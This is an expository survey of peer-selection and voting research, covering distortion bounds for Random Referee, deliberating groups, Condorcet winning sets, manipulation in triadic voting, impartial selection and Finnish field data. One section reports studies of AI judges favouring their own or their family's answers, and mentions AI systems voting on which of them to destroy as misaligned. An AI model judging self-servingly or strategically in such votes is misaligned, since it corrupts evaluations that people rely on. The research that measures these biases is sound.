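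Three questions are enough to keep this ratio bounded. *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a rule called Random Referee. The rule draws three voters at random, asks the first two for their favourite candidates, and lets the third choose between them. Its distortion is at most 4.583, however many voters and candidates there are.

The reason is that the winner is fairly close to the best candidate whenever two of the three voters are close to it. If both proposers are close, both of their favourites are fairly close too. If only one proposer is close but the referee is as well, the referee can choose that proposer's favourite and won't choose anything much further away. Let u and v be the distances of the two proposers from the best candidate, and w the distance of the referee. The winner is then at most 2a from the best candidate, where a is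 the smaller of max(u, v) and w + min(u, v).

Let μ be the average voter's distance from the best candidate. The average voter's distance from the winner is at most μ + 2a, whose square is μ² + 4μa + 4a². Since a is at most u + v, its average is at most 2μ. Since a² is at most uw + vw + uv, its average is at most 3μ². So the expected square is at most μ² + 8μ² + 12μ² = 21μ². Fain and colleagues call the ratio of the expected square to μ² the squared distortion. It is at most 21, and the square root of 21 gives the bound of 4.583.

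An even simpler rule, Random Dictatorship, returns one random voter's favourite and has a lower distortion of 3, but its occasional failures can be severe. Suppose 9,999 people hold nearly the same opinion and one person stands far away. Random Dictatorship picks the outlier's favourite once in 10,000 runs, and the total distance is then almost 10,000 times the minimum. This adds about 1 to the expected ratio but about 10,000 to the expected squared ratio. Random Referee returns the outlier's favourite only if the outlier fills two of the three places, which happens about three times in 100 million runs and adds only about 3 to the expected squared ratio.

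When the raters are also candidates, each person's favourite is their own proposal, so the organiser doesn't have to ask for it. Random Referee then needs only one comparison in total, and the other participants do nothing. It amounts to the first round of the Hot-or-Not rule. The bounds also improve, because a proposer's favourite is exactly where the proposer is. Repeating the calculation with this change bounds the squared distortion by 10 and the distortion by 3.2.

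In the Euclidean plane, with ordinary straight-line distance, Fain and colleagues proved that the factor is at most 1.97 in this case. They showed that any worse arrangement would imply a bad set of only five points, then searched a fine grid of five-point sets by computer and found no bad ones. They conjecture that the true value is 1.75 or less. Without a comparison, choosing a random participant's proposal already guarantees a factor of 2, and asking voters only for their few top choices can't guarantee anything better in large groups. One comparison therefore improves the guarantee from 2 to 1.97, or to 1.75 or less if the conjecture is right.

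### Why a constant factor can be weak

A bound of 2 or 4.583 may not rule out any candidate. If participants are spread evenly along a line, their average distance is half the line's length to the most extreme proposal and a quarter of its length to the median, so the worst choice has a factor of 2. Goel and Lee object to constant-factor results in general because even the worst candidate often satisfies them.

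Proposals with similar factors can also differ greatly in rank. Among 10,000 evenly spread proposals, one that is 1,000 places from the median has a factor of only 1.04. The triads would typically choose one 50 places from the median, with a factor of about 1.0001. A constant bound helps protect against outliers winning by chance when most people agree, but it does little to help find the best of many reasonable proposals.

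Even an exact Condorcet winner doesn't have a strong guarantee by this measure. Peters (2026), in *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets*, restates the known result that a candidate who gets at least a share s of the votes against every rival has distortion at most 2/s − 1. For a Condorcet winner, s is at least one half, so its distortion is at most 3. No rule that chooses one candidate from the voters' rankings without using chance can guarantee less than 3.

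Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose A and B are one mile apart, 51 voters stand almost halfway between them but slightly nearer A, and 49 voters stand at B. A wins the vote, but the voters' total distance to A is about 74.5 miles, compared with 25.5 for B, a ratio of 2.9. The organiser can't correct for this by choosing B, because the same votes could come from 51 people who stand at A and 49 who stand almost halfway but slightly nearer B.

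### Groups that take strength of preference into account

Discussion might supply the missing information. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) assumes that a random group of k voters discusses two candidates and then reports one preference. In its averaging model, the group prefers the candidate with the smaller total distance to its members. In the example above, one person at B outweighs two who are nearly indifferent. A random group of three contains at least one person at B 87% of the time, so B now wins most discussions.

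Goel and colleagues use Copeland's rule to choose a winner from the groups' reports. The rule picks the candidate that wins the most pairwise contests, and its distortion is 5 with individual votes. In the averaging model, the distortion falls to 4.41 with pairs and to at most 2.78 with groups of three. The latter is below 3, the lowest distortion that any rule without discussion or chance can guarantee.

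In a second model, the group's choice is random, and people who care more have more influence on it. The distortion is at most 3.35 for pairs, 2.31 for groups of three and 1.91 for groups of four. No rule that uses only individual rankings, even a randomized one, can guarantee a distortion below 2.11, so groups of four do better than any such rule. In both models the distortion approaches 1 as the groups grow.

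The question put to the group makes a large difference to the distortion. Suppose one compromise candidate is just over one unit from every voter, and each possible group of k people has a special candidate one unit from its members and three units from everyone else. If each group names its favourite among all the candidates, it names its special candidate, so the compromise is never named and the distortion stays close to 3. If each group instead chooses between two candidates that the organiser has selected, the compromise can win.

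The results of Goel and colleagues are about idealised discussions, in which members know how strongly they feel and the group combines this information as the model specifies. The method would also take a lot of work in the city's case. In the averaging model, the number of groups grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but each group must be able to rank all the candidates, and ten thousand proposals would be as hard for three people to read as for one.

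### Several winners in place of one

An organiser can also relax the requirement for a single winner. Cembrano and Shahkarami (2025), in *Metric Distortion in Peer Selection*, study groups that elect a committee from their own members. If opinions lie on a line and everyone submits a complete ranking, choosing a single winner is easy. Because the voters are also the candidates, the organiser can work out their order along the line from the rankings and pick the median person, whose distortion is 1.

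One method for choosing a committee of k picks the k middle people and judges the committee by each voter's total distance to its members. Choosing 10 out of 100 people this way has a distortion of at most 1.03. When the candidates are separate from the voters, the best possible guarantee for a committee of ten is above 2, so having the voters as candidates helps a great deal. But if voters care only about their nearest representative, no rule based on rankings can guarantee a constant bound on distortion for committees of two or more.

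When opinions do not lie on a line, an organiser can choose a Condorcet winning set, which is a set of candidates such that no majority prefers any one outsider to every member. In the town's cycle, the park and the library form such a set because only Carla prefers the pool to both.

Such a set never has to be large. In *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces*, Lassota, Vetta and von Stengel (2024) repeat a short argument for a set whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The organiser adds the candidate who beats the most others to the set, removes that candidate and everyone it beats from the pool, and does the same with the rest. For 10,000 candidates, the set has at most 14 members. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025) proved in *A Few Good Choices* that five candidates are enough in every election, however many voters or candidates there are.

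*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, which draws the candidates at random from a carefully chosen distribution. A voter's score for a candidate is the probability that the voter prefers that candidate to a random draw from this distribution. For any threshold t, there is a distribution under which no candidate scores above t with more than a fraction 1 − t of voters.

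If five candidates are drawn, on average at most a share t⁵ of the voters rank all five below the threshold. Any other voter who prefers an outsider to all five must give that outsider a score above t. The outsider's support is therefore at most 1 − t + t⁵, which is 46.5% when t is about 0.67. With four candidates the same calculation gives 53%, which doesn't rule out a majority. Some elections require three candidates, but it is not known whether any require more.

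As the set grows, the share of voters who can prefer any one outsider to the whole set falls roughly in inverse proportion to the set's size. *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs* (2026) gives the best general bound for a set of size k as about 4.91/k, which is just under a quarter of the voters for a set of 20.

In a plane, the sets can be smaller. Lassota and colleagues proved that four candidates are enough if distance is the sum of the differences on the two scales, as in the ice-cream example. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (de Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026) shows that four are also enough for straight-line distance, and that three are enough for the summed distance if the candidates are the voters themselves.

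Their results for a single winner are more relevant to the city's problem. When opinions lie in a plane with straight-line distance, there is always some participant's proposal that no rival beats with more than two-thirds of the votes. With summed distance, the limit is three-quarters. When voters can rank candidates in any way, no such limit exists, because preferences can form a cycle in which every candidate loses to some rival by nearly all the votes.

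A Condorcet winning set can still leave out an obvious compromise. Suppose five equal factions each have their own favourite and all share the same second choice. The five favourites form a Condorcet winning set, but the shared second choice would beat each of them by 80% to 20%. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections*, therefore require that for every outsider, the set includes a member that the outsider can't beat by more than a small margin. If the outsider may get up to 55% against that member, a shortlist of about 157 is enough for any number of candidates. Lowering the limit to 51% raises this to about 3,900.

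None of these results yet gives the organiser a procedure that needs little computation and few comparisons. Peters notes that the known proofs for sets of constant size don't provide an efficient way to find such a set. They show that a suitable random distribution exists, but computing it would take far more information than a few comparisons per person. Peters also shows that some set of five has a distortion of at most 2.74 if each voter counts only the distance to the nearest member. This is a modest improvement on 3, and the organiser would still need a way to choose one of the five.

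### What each guarantee assumes

| Assumption about opinions | Procedure | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Triads that choose a member | Typically about ½√n places from the median | O(log² n) comparisons per person |
| Line | Median from full rankings | Exact median | A complete ranking from everyone |
| Star | Triads that choose a member | The hub wins if enough people are there | Not proved |
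| Median graph, every node occupied | Triads that may choose an outsider | Factor 1 + O(√(log n/n)) | O(log² n) meetings per person |
| Plane, raters are candidates | Random Referee | Factor below 1.97 | One comparison in total |
| Any metric space | Random Referee | Factor at most 4.583 | Two favourites and one comparison |
| Any metric space | Groups of three, averaging model | Factor at most 2.78 | Groups able to order all candidates |
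| None | Condorcet winning set | Five candidates | No efficient method known |

Lassota and colleagues show that any set of rankings fits some metric space with enough dimensions. When voters and candidates are separate, the rankings therefore can't disprove the assumption of a metric space. The assumption then matters only because it gives "total distance" a meaning.

When the raters are candidates, the assumption makes distance symmetric between people, so if Anna's proposal is close to Ben's views, Ben's proposal must be equally close to Anna's. A difference in quality breaks this symmetry. If Ben has drafted his budget well and Anna hasn't, Anna may like Ben's proposal much more than Ben likes hers, even though they want the same policy. Honest votes can then split one each, and the person opposite the longest side of the triangle may lose.

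## Raters who judge a contest they are in

Differences in quality can split a triad's votes one each by accident, but a dishonest voter can also split them on purpose. Participants in a triad don't vote on their own entries, but they can still vote down a strong rival.

### A tie that pays

Goel and Lee give an example with four participants, who stand at 0, 5, 6 and 7 on a line and each have one ball in an urn. Suppose the organiser draws the balls for 0, 5 and 7. If everyone votes honestly, 0 and 7 vote for 5, and 5 votes for 7. So 5 wins, and the urn then holds three balls for 5 and one for 6.

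The participant at 7 can do better by voting for 0, which gives each of the three one vote. Honest voters who rank proposals by distance can't produce a three-way tie, so Goel and Lee take it as a sign of manipulation, and their simplest rule removes all three balls from the urn. That leaves only 6, who is one unit from 7. If 7 had voted honestly, 5 would have gone on to win seven times out of eight, and the winner would have been 1.875 units from 7 on average.

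So the penalty isn't enough by itself. It costs 7 a ball, but 7 was about to lose that ball anyway.

### The middle participant's spare vote

The participant at 5 can prevent this. The middle member's vote can't change the result of an honest triad, so the middle member can use it as a threat. Suppose this participant votes for 0, although 7 is closer. The table shows what each outer member could then achieve if everyone votes honestly in later rounds.

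| Votes | Result | Urn afterwards | Winner's average distance from 0 | Winner's average distance from 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 votes for 7, others honest | 5 wins | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.125 | 1.875 |
| 5 votes for 7, 7 votes for 0 | Tie | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 votes for 0, others honest | 5 wins | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.125 | 1.875 |
| 5 votes for 0, 7 votes for 0 | 0 wins | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 0.75 | 6.25 |
| 5 votes for 0, 0 votes for 7 | Tie | 6 | 6 | 1 |

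Once the participant at 5 votes for 0, the participant at 7 can no longer force a tie, because a dishonest vote from 7 would elect 0, the worst result for 7. The participant at 0 could force a tie by voting for 7, but has no reason to, because 6 is further from 0 than 5 is. In general, only the person who receives the middle member's vote can force a tie. The middle member should therefore vote for an outer member who would rather the middle proposal win than the organiser remove all three balls.

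Goel and Lee call a way of voting quasi-truthful if it produces the same outcome as honest voting, even though some votes are dishonest. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing their own strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. In a quasi-truthful Nash equilibrium, each participant wins with the same probability as if everyone had voted honestly, so the coin-toss formula and the bound on comparisons still hold.

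The proof assumes that participants stand on a line and have concave utility, which means that each extra unit of distance costs them at least as much as the one before. It proceeds by induction on the number of balls:

1. With one or two balls, nobody votes. With three, a tie removes every ball, and the organiser picks one of the three people at random. Let the middle participant be d₁ away from the left one and d₂ away from the right one. A random winner is (2d₁ + d₂)/3 away from the left participant on average, which is no improvement on d₁ if d₁ is at most d₂. The outer participant who is closer to the middle therefore gains nothing from a tie. Concavity strengthens this, because it gives more weight to the risk of a distant winner.
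2. With n balls, a tie leaves n − 3. If the strategy is already an equilibrium for n − 3 balls, the coin-toss formula gives the value of a tie to each person. Goel and Lee show that at least one outer member prefers a win for the middle, and the middle member votes for that person.
3. The other outer member can only hand the win to the person at the far end. To show that this never helps, Goel and Lee imagine two urns with the same sequence of draws. The member follows the strategy in one urn and plays as cleverly as possible in the other. After every draw, each ball in the first urn is at least as close to the member as its counterpart in the second, so the final winner is too.

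The concave utility assumption rules out people who care only about winning. When three balls are left, an outer member can't win an honest vote, but a tie gives them a one-in-three chance. If both outer members think this way, the middle member can't safely vote for either. The defence is therefore better suited to a city budget, where people care which policy wins, than to a contest for a prize.

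To vote well, the middle member also needs to know where all the remaining balls lie and how other people value distance. The participant at 7, for example, wanted a tie only because a ball at 6 was still in the urn. This is a drawback, because the protocol's main attraction is that nobody needs to know the line. A second tie rule reduces the problem. After a tie the three people vote again, and the organiser removes their balls only if they tie a second time. The middle member can now vote for either neighbour at first and switch after a tie. If the member at 5 first votes for 7, and the member at 7 forces a tie, the member at 5 votes for 0 in the repeat, and the member at 7 has to return to an honest vote. The middle member only has to recognise that the other two proposals differ more from each other than either does from the middle one.

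### Bargaining on median graphs

In 2012 Goel and Lee doubted that a simple extension of this defence would work in more than one dimension. Their later result for median graphs uses a different procedure, in which the three members bargain and may choose an outsider's opinion. One member proposes an alternative to the current winning opinion, all three vote, and the majority's choice becomes the current winner. If the vote is split, the member who lost makes the next proposal. A proposer can also move to end the meeting, which needs two votes.

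Goel and Lee prove that a strategy they call truthful bargaining is a subgame perfect Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it at any stage, whatever has happened before. Under this strategy, members always vote honestly. A proposer considers the opinions that lie on shortest paths from the current winner both to their own opinion and to another member's, and proposes the one closest to their own. If there are none, the proposer moves to end the meeting.

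In the ice-cream example, Anna wants sweetness 1 and fattiness 5, Ben wants 3 and 2, and Carla wants 6 and 4. Suppose Ben's flavour is the current winner and Anna proposes first. She and Carla both want more fat than Ben, so she proposes sweetness 3 and fattiness 4, the flavour she likes best among those on the way from Ben's to Carla's. Anna and Carla vote for it. Ben lost, so he proposes next, but any change back towards his own flavour would be further from what both of the others want. He therefore proposes ending the meeting, which leaves the group at its median flavour.

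The guarantees for honest participants on median graphs therefore also hold for strategic ones. The proof assumes that a never-ending vote is the worst outcome for everyone, which rules out stalling as a tactic.

### Allies, duplicates and honest mistakes

Both equilibria protect only against people who act alone. Two allies who land in the same triad can vote for each other. Whichever ally the third person votes for then has two votes and wins, even if the third person stands exactly between them. A bloc that holds 10% of the balls fills at least two of the three places in only 2.8% of draws, but a bloc that has grown to 40% does so in 35%.

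An author who enters under two names has such an alliance automatically, without having to vote dishonestly. Two near-identical proposals are closer to each other than to any third one, so one of them wins every triad that contains both. Duplicates also shift the median, which is the protocol's target. Adding 100 false participants at one end of the line moves it by 50 places, as much as the protocol's standard deviation with 10,000 participants. The organiser has to check identities, because nothing in the voting procedure exposes the fraud.

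Honest mistakes can look exactly like manipulation. Suppose each voter picks the wrong proposal with probability e, independently of the others. The middle member wins if both outer members vote correctly, which has probability (1 − e)². A tie occurs if the outer member who received the middle member's vote makes a mistake and the other outer member doesn't, which has probability e(1 − e). With an error rate of 10%, the middle member wins 81% of the time, an outer member wins 10% of the time, and the other 9% are ties that nobody intended.

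If every tie removes three balls, an urn of 10,000 would lose about 2,700 balls in the first 10,000 rounds. The removals don't favour either side of the line, since an average triad has the same mix of opinions as the urn, but a smaller urn gives a less accurate result. If the organiser repeats tied votes and the new errors are independent, unintended removals fall to about 0.8% of triads. In a simpler variant from 2016, Goel and Lee leave the urn unchanged after a tie. Honest mistakes then only waste time, and in the four-person example the manipulation no longer helps the person who tries it, because with all four balls still in the urn, the eventual winner is 2 units from 7 on average, compared with 1.875 after an honest vote.

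### Rules under which nobody can vote themselves closer to winning

A separate line of research assumes that people care only about winning. A selection rule is impartial if a person's chance of winning doesn't depend on that person's own votes. Triads with tie penalties are not impartial, because an outer member of the last three can raise their chance of winning from zero to one-third by forcing a tie.

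In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) let each person nominate any number of others and look for an impartial rule that picks somebody with many nominations. No rule can do this reliably without using chance. Suppose Anna and Ben nominate each other, nobody else has a nomination, and the rule picks Anna. If Ben withdraws his nomination, impartiality requires that he still loses, although he is now the only person with a nomination.

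Randomness helps. The random partition rule from Alon and colleagues works like this:

1. Toss a coin for each person to divide everyone into two groups.
2. Toss another coin to decide which group will supply the winner.
3. Count only the nominations that come from the other group, and pick the person with the most.

The people who choose the winner are already out of the running, so no vote that counts can affect the voter's own chance. On average, the winner has at least a quarter as many nominations as the most popular person. The quarter is the product of two halves, which are the chance that the second coin picks the most popular person's group and the share of nominations that cross between the groups. A vote between the two groups' winners couldn't replace that coin, because a member of one group could then help a weak opponent from the other into the final.

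Felix Fischer and Max Klimm raised the guarantee to one-half in *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013). Their rule lines people up in random order and keeps a provisional winner. Each new person takes over if they have more nominations from people earlier in the line, not counting one from the provisional winner. A person's own nominations count only after that person is out of the running. No impartial rule can guarantee more than half. If Anna and Ben nominate each other, at least one of them, say Anna, has at most an even chance of winning. Under an impartial rule, her chance can't rise if she withdraws her nomination of Ben, even though she is then the only nominee.

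These limits come from cases with very few nominations. Bousquet, Norin and Vetta (2014) prove in *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* that an impartial rule can get as close to the maximum as the organiser likes if the most popular person has enough nominations, and the number required doesn't grow with the size of the crowd. A guess at the most popular person also helps. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025) study this in *Impartial Selection with Predictions* for the case where everyone makes exactly one nomination. Putting the guessed person last in the line, where all their nominations can count, gives the best possible result if the guess is right and at least half of it if the guess is wrong.

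These rules also fail when raters have allies. Alon and colleagues show that a rule that stops even pairs of people from profiting together can do hardly better than a random draw. Among 10,000 people, the only person with a nomination might have just a 1 in 9,999 chance of winning. Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, find that a rule that counts only neutral people's reports can always pick somebody who deserves to win, provided the organiser knows who is neutral towards whom and any two candidates share at least one neutral acquaintance. They also find that if the organiser doesn't know the ties between people, no rule can guarantee a deserving winner and also make honesty everyone's best strategy.

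Funding bodies face the same problem when applicants review each other. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) describes a proposal by Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari to allocate telescope time this way, which a programme of the US National Science Foundation later adopted. Rules on conflicts of interest offer little protection, because an applicant near the cut-off can gain by marking down a stranger, as *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (2023) points out. Merrifield and Saari also worried that review by competitors might favour safe and mediocre work, a concern that *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) takes up. Impartiality doesn't address this concern, which matters for a telescope committee because it may want an unusual proposal, whereas a city voting on its deficit wants a central one.

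Impartial selection doesn't solve the city's problem either. The participant at 7 lost their ball whichever way they voted, and lied to get a winner closer to their own opinion. An impartial rule doesn't remove that motive. Nominations also require people to have read enough proposals to know which ones deserve support, and triads were meant to spare them that work.

### Do AI judges favour their own answers?

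A judge can be biased without voting strategically, which requires a goal and some idea of how a vote will affect the result. An AI judge might favour answers that resemble its own even if it has nothing to gain. A penalty for ties wouldn't deter such a judge and would only remove answers from the urn. Cembrano and colleagues have strategic behaviour in mind when they discuss proposals for AI systems to vote on which of them to destroy as misaligned. The experiments on self-preference measure bias, since the judges in them aren't competing for anything.

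Self-preference is hard to measure mainly because a strong model that usually votes for its own answers may be right. Researchers therefore look at questions on which the judge's answer was worse than its rival's. But a model that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, so a vote for its own answer could reflect either self-preference or poor judgment. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) separates the two explanations by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. If the judge is just as likely to vote for the replacement, the cause is poor judgment rather than self-preference.

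They reran four earlier experiments in this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers. Confusion accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference varied between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, Llama 3.3 70B was 23 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B was 13 points less likely to. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting didn't consistently reduce self-preference, and it increased it in some Qwen models. On open-ended tasks, other AI models decided which answer was worse, so their errors may affect those results.

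Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from what the models judged. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, 30 times. Every model then rated all 300 selections three times on a seven-point scale, with the source hidden. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. The average advantage was 0.003 points after adjusting for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and leaving out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection half the time, five times better than chance.

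In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labeled each selection as either the judge's "own selection" or the work of another language model, and half of these labels were false. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, by about 0.4 points on average, whether or not the label was true. The selection's true source had no measurable effect on the scores.

An organiser can therefore easily remove the effect of the label by hiding authorship, but a judge can still respond to the style of ordinary text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used three other models as a standard of quality, found that both the style of the answers and the data used in a judge's later training affect self-preference, and that changing either can reduce it. There may often be little self-preference left for rewriting to remove. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their test on a reading-comprehension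 task that earlier researchers had used to study paraphrasing. After the correction, two of the three models showed no self-preference, and for the third, Llama 4 Scout, it fell from 35 to 6.5 points.

### Panels of models that judge one another

A triad of models would avoid self-preference in the narrow sense, because no member votes on its own answer, but a model could still favour other models from its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Who Judges Matters*, using four older families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family, which never saw its own answers, compared every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders to offset position bias, which made 9,312 judgments in total.

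Comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers keeps answer quality out of the measurement of bias. Yi's answers, for instance, got 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. All four families got more support from their own judge than from the others, by 3.4 points for Llama, 8.4 for Gemma, and 6.7 on average. The more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, is misleading. It makes Qwen look strongly biased because Qwen's answers were the best, and Yi almost neutral because Yi's were the worst.

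The advantage did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for answer length, estimated quality or the verdicts of human raters who didn't know which model had written each answer. The human check is noisy, since the two raters agreed on only two-thirds of the answers. But judges also found their own family's text easier to predict, word by word, and adjusting for this familiarity reduced the estimated bias by 61%. Since the effect comes largely from the text itself, removing the models' names wouldn't prevent it.

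An advantage of this size matters in a triad. Suppose two members belong to one family and the third doesn't, and all three answers are equally good. Without bias, both relatives vote for the outsider 25% of the time. If each relative votes for the other with a probability of 55%, as the judges did on average for their own families, this falls to about 20%. The two relatives are then a weak version of the allies who always vote for each other, although neither is trying to win. Copying the winner over the losers puts more of that family's answers in the urn, so triads with two relatives become more common in later rounds.

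An organiser could refuse to count a judge's votes on answers from its own family, or give each family equal weight on the panel. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of panel changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families. But excluding votes within a family doesn't remove all favouritism based on familiarity. If a judge favours text it finds easy to predict, it will also favour answers from other families that read like its own.

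## Field studies in which people judge each other's proposals

Nobody seems to have published a field trial of Triadic Consensus. But people have judged each other's proposals in many real consultations, usually by voting on a small selection of them. Goel and Lee themselves used this simpler method in Finland.

### A Finnish law on off-road traffic

In 2013, Finland's Ministry of the Environment asked the public to help reform the law on driving snowmobiles and all-terrain vehicles off-road. People named problems with the existing law, proposed solutions and then evaluated them. Lee and colleagues studied the evaluation, in which 308 people judged 240 ideas on 41 topics. No topic had more than 15 ideas, so the raters far outnumbered the candidates.

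One topic was how to regulate new routes across private land when the owner objects. The five ideas ranged from giving landowners a veto to allowing a route wherever one was needed. Opinions on this topic might well fall along a single line, but the method didn't require them to.

The website assigned each person a random mix of tasks, with an average of 44 ideas to rate from one to five stars, 25 pairs to compare and 15 longer lists to rank. Ranking six ideas gives 15 pairwise comparisons, so the 308 people supplied 72,003 comparisons, or about 234 each.

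Longer lists also saved time. According to the study's fitted line, people took about 17 seconds to compare two ideas and about a minute to rank six. Triads would probably need 15 to 20 comparisons from each of 10,000 people, which would take each person about five minutes at 17 seconds per pair. But the Finnish ideas were only a sentence or two long, so comparing two city budgets would take longer.

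The star ratings looked less reliable. After giving an idea one star, people gave the next idea one star 41% of the time and five stars 16% of the time. After a five-star rating, the figures were 22% and 39%. Lee and colleagues conclude that each rating influenced the next. However, a mix of strict and generous raters would produce the same pattern without that influence, because a strict rater often gives one star twice in a row. Comparisons avoid the problem of differing strictness, since a rater's strictness applies equally to both ideas.

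Of the 41 topics, 38 had a Condorcet winner. This high share is less informative because some topics had few ideas. Five had only two, which can't form a cycle, and another ten had only three. Even so, if people had ranked the ideas at random, about ten topics would have lacked a Condorcet winner instead of three. The results come from a little over one-eighth of all possible comparisons, so the recorded winners of some close matches may be wrong.

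Lee and colleagues describe the evaluators as citizens voting on proposals they had created, but they don't report how many of the 308 had written a proposal or whether authors judged their own. They also had no outside measure of quality, so the study can show which ideas these people preferred but not whether those ideas would make a good law.

### Estimating scores from random comparisons

Lee and colleagues used the data to test a sampling method so simple that "one does not know whether to be delighted or disappointed":

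1. Pick a participant and two ideas at random.
2. Ask which idea the participant prefers, and give that idea a point.
3. Repeat this N times and rank the ideas by their points.

An idea's Borda score is the number of comparisons it would win if everyone compared every pair of ideas. Its chance of winning a random comparison is proportional to this score, so the points estimate the score as an opinion poll estimates support for a party. As in a poll, the total number of comparisons needed doesn't depend on how many people take part.

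Suppose the organiser wants the estimated win rate of each of m ideas to be within ε of its true value, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Each idea appears in about 2N/m of the comparisons. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sum of independent outcomes is likely to stray from its average, puts the chance of a larger error for any one idea at no more than 2e^(−ε²N/2m). Adding this up over all m ideas and setting the result equal to δ gives

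N = (2m/ε²) ln(2m/δ),

or O((m/ε²) log(m/δ)). If there are as many people as ideas, the number of comparisons per person grows only with the logarithm of m.

But the formula's constants are large. With 100 ideas and both ε and δ at 0.05, it gives about 660,000 comparisons, or 660 each for 1,000 people. To estimate how many the method needs in practice, Lee and colleagues treated the comparisons collected on each topic as the truth, shuffled them 100 times, and recorded how many it took for the average error to fall to 0.05. That number grew roughly linearly with the number of ideas, and extrapolating to 100 ideas gives their figure of 18.6 comparisons per person.

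That figure is probably too low. The samples came from the same limited pool that defined the right answer, so the error had to reach zero when the pool ran out. The rules for assigning tasks suggest that a topic with 15 ideas had a pool of about 5,200 comparisons, and the fitted line reaches an error of 0.05 after 2,350 of them. If every comparison were new, a rough calculation for 100 ideas gives about 76 comparisons per person for an error of 0.05 and 19 for an error of 0.1. Lee and colleagues note that subtracting a point from the losing idea would halve the number needed.

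For the city's 10,000 proposals and 10,000 residents, the same calculation gives about 800 comparisons per person, even with the subtraction. On a line, triads would probably need only 15 to 20. Random sampling needs far more because it uses most of its votes on proposals with no chance of winning. Lee and colleagues also describe a version that drops an idea once it is clearly behind, which reduces the number of comparisons most when a few ideas are far ahead of the rest.

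New ideas can arrive while people are voting, and each one changes the Borda scores of the others. When a new idea is added to k existing ones, the organiser can avoid starting again by reusing each old comparison with probability (k − 1)/k and otherwise asking somebody to compare the old idea with the new one. The result is the same as if the new idea had been there from the start, and the total number of comparisons grows by only about a logarithmic factor.

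### What sampling gives up

The sampling method doesn't need opinions to lie on a line, because a Borda score exists for any set of rankings. The raters don't have to be candidates either. The tradeoff for this generality is that the organiser can't prove the result.

Earlier research showed that finding even an approximate Borda winner takes on the order of m comparisons per participant if an outsider must be able to verify the result from the method's records. Random sampling avoids this limit because its records don't allow that check. An outsider can't tell an unlucky sample from a lucky one, so people have to trust that the organiser chose the comparisons at random and that nobody tampered with them.

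Finding an approximate Condorcet winner (by the vote-share definition) takes more work because the organiser needs to know the results of individual matches. Lee and colleagues draw random pairs of ideas and ask a random group of participants to vote on each pair. An idea earns a point if it gets at least a share (1 − 2ε)/2 of the votes, so both ideas can earn a point in a close match. The method needs on the order of (m/ε²) log(m/δ) pairs. Multiplying by the number of voters per pair brings in another factor of 1/ε² and another logarithm, for a total of O((m/ε⁴) log²(m/(δε²))) votes.

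If an ε-Condorcet winner exists, the idea with the most points is a 3ε-Condorcet winner with probability at least 1 − δ. If none exists, the theorem gives no guarantee. At ε = 0.05, the factor 1/ε⁴ is 160,000, so for 100 ideas the bound is 16 million comparisons before constants and logarithms. If 1,000 people each compared every pair of those ideas, they would make only 4.95 million comparisons, so the bound is useful only for much larger crowds. Lee and colleagues tested only the Borda method on the Finnish data.

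### Three random pairs per voter

Hansen, in *The Random Pairs Voting Rule*, tested another way to find Condorcet winners from a few comparisons. Each voter gets a ballot with a few randomly chosen pairs of candidates, and the winner is the candidate with the highest score, calculated as matches won minus matches lost.

Hansen tried this on 61,566 elections constructed from Yahoo users' ratings of musical artists. Each election had seven artists whom at least 60,000 people had rated, and each simulated ballot contained only three of the 21 possible pairs. When a Condorcet winner existed, the rule chose it 95.4% of the time, compared with 81.5% for Borda's rule on full ballots and 60.6% for plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite.

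Only 70 of the elections, or 0.11%, had no Condorcet winner, compared with 35.7% in earlier simulations of seven-candidate elections with random preferences. This supports the Finnish finding that cycles are rare, but the elections are far from independent because they all draw on the same 500 popular artists. The data also contain many ties, since about two-thirds of the ratings were 0, 90 or 100. The raters were listeners, not the artists themselves.

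Three pairs per ballot were enough because there were so many voters. With 60,000 voters, each of the 21 matches gets about 8,600 votes, and chance shifts the result by only about half a percentage point. But with 10,000 candidates, Hansen's formula for ballot length would give each voter 14 pairs. If 10,000 people voted, their 140,000 votes would be spread across 50 million possible matches, and more than 99% of the matches would get no votes. Each candidate would appear in only about 28 comparisons, so its win rate would have an error of about nine percentage points.

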